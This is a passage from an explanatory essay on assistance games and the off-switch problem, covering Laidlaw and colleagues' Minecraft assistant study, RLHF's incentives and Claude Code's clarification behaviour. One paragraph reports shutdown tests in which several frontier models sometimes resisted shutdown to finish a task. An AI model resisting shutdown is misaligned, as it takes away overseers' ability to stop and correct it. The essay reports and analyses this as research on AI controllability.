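Training an assistant this way requires a simulated human, and Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight. They recorded five people building houses and measured how well each simulation predicted their actions. A lower prediction error is better:

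| Simulated human | Prediction error | House built after 3 minutes | After 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approximately noisily rational | 12.23 | 79% | 100% |
| Near-optimal planner | 6.85 | 82% | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 9% | 71% |
| Imitates people and plans | 1.98 | 26% | 91% |
| Real people | – | 25% | 95% |

If the errors use natural logarithms, as is usual, the noisily rational model typically gave a person's actual move a probability of about one in 200,000, and the model that imitates and plans gave it one in seven. The assistants that trained with the first two models performed worst. A noisier version of the noisily rational model might have done better, since the one tested built far faster than people do. But these results are strong evidence against assuming noisy rationality in long tasks, where people have habits that random mistakes don't explain.

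Sixteen people then tested the assistant. Each built the same house five times, once for practice and then in four conditions in random order: alone, with the new assistant, with an expert human, and with an assistant that had learned to imitate the expert. Participants rated the new assistant's helpfulness 3.1 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They needed significantly fewer actions with the new assistant than alone. When someone broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the new assistant often inferred the mistake and broke the rest.

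These results show that a machine can act usefully while unsure of the goal, even when the number of possible goals is enormous. The study didn't test whether the assistant would accept being switched off, because the game had no off switch and participants couldn't order the assistant to stop. The test houses also came from the same collection as the training houses, so the assistant's starting belief was roughly accurate. No mistake could do lasting harm, because either player could break a wrong block. The study also didn't compare the method with full RLHF, since the imitator corresponds only to an earlier stage of language model training.

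### Language models

RLHF gives a language model little incentive to maintain uncertainty about what a user wants. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that RLHF rewards single answers that people rate highly, which discourages the model from asking questions first. Benavoli and colleagues note that the reward model gives each answer a single score with no measure of how uncertain that score is. By their theorem, a machine that treats such an estimate as certain never waits for a human who can make mistakes.

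Current systems do ask questions, though. Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic says it trains the model to do this. When Claude Code stops, it does so 35% of the time to offer a choice between approaches and 11% of the time to get approval before acting. Users most often interrupt to supply missing technical facts or corrections (32% of interruptions). So people often know something the machine doesn't, as the argument for waiting requires. Anthropic cautions that the model may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

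Evidence on whether present systems accept human control is less encouraging. Benavoli and colleagues cite shutdown tests by Schlatter and colleagues (2025) in which models including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted shutdown to finish a task. Most models were more likely to resist when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt than when it was in the user's message, even though the system prompt is meant to take precedence over other instructions.

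A model's resistance to shutdown in tests doesn't establish that it has a utility function. Benavoli and colleagues discuss these tests in the same terms as the coffee robot, which resists because it gives finishing the task a higher utility than stopping. But training that rewards finished tasks could also produce a habit of pushing past obstacles, without any calculation of what would be lost in a shutdown. The expected utility theorem doesn't show that the model has a utility function either, because it applies only to agents with consistent preferences, and a model whose choices change with the wording of a request may not have them.

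It is also doubtful that present systems act on the kind of beliefs the models assume. A language model produces probabilities for the next piece of text, not for whether a refund is worth +4 or −6 to the shop. It may internally represent something like such probabilities about value, but RLHF doesn't require it to. The Minecraft assistant is closer to the formal models because its network explicitly estimates which house the human wants. But it performed just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned off the search and let the network choose moves directly. A system can therefore use an explicit belief to help learn its policy and later act without calculating expected rewards from that belief.

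The proof that uncertainty leads a machine to wait applies to machines that weigh the value of asking a question. So does the argument that a machine will stop asking once it has learned what people want. If a model asks because its developers trained it to, neither argument shows whether it will keep asking.

Laidlaw and colleagues suggest bringing language models closer to the theory by treating a whole conversation as an assistance game. One model would play a user with a hidden task, and another would judge at the end whether the assistant had completed it. The assistant would then have a reason to ask about unclear requests and less reason to mislead the user into thinking it had succeeded. They have not yet tried this, and it would rely on a language model to imitate users. The Minecraft results suggest that a poor imitation of people would produce a poor assistant.

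Researchers could also test whether a model's questions follow the off-switch game's predictions. The model should ask more often when a mistake would do more harm, and less often when each question takes more of the user's time or the user has been unreliable. Claude Code asks more questions on complex tasks, which is consistent with asking when it is unsure but doesn't show whether it takes the user's reliability into account.
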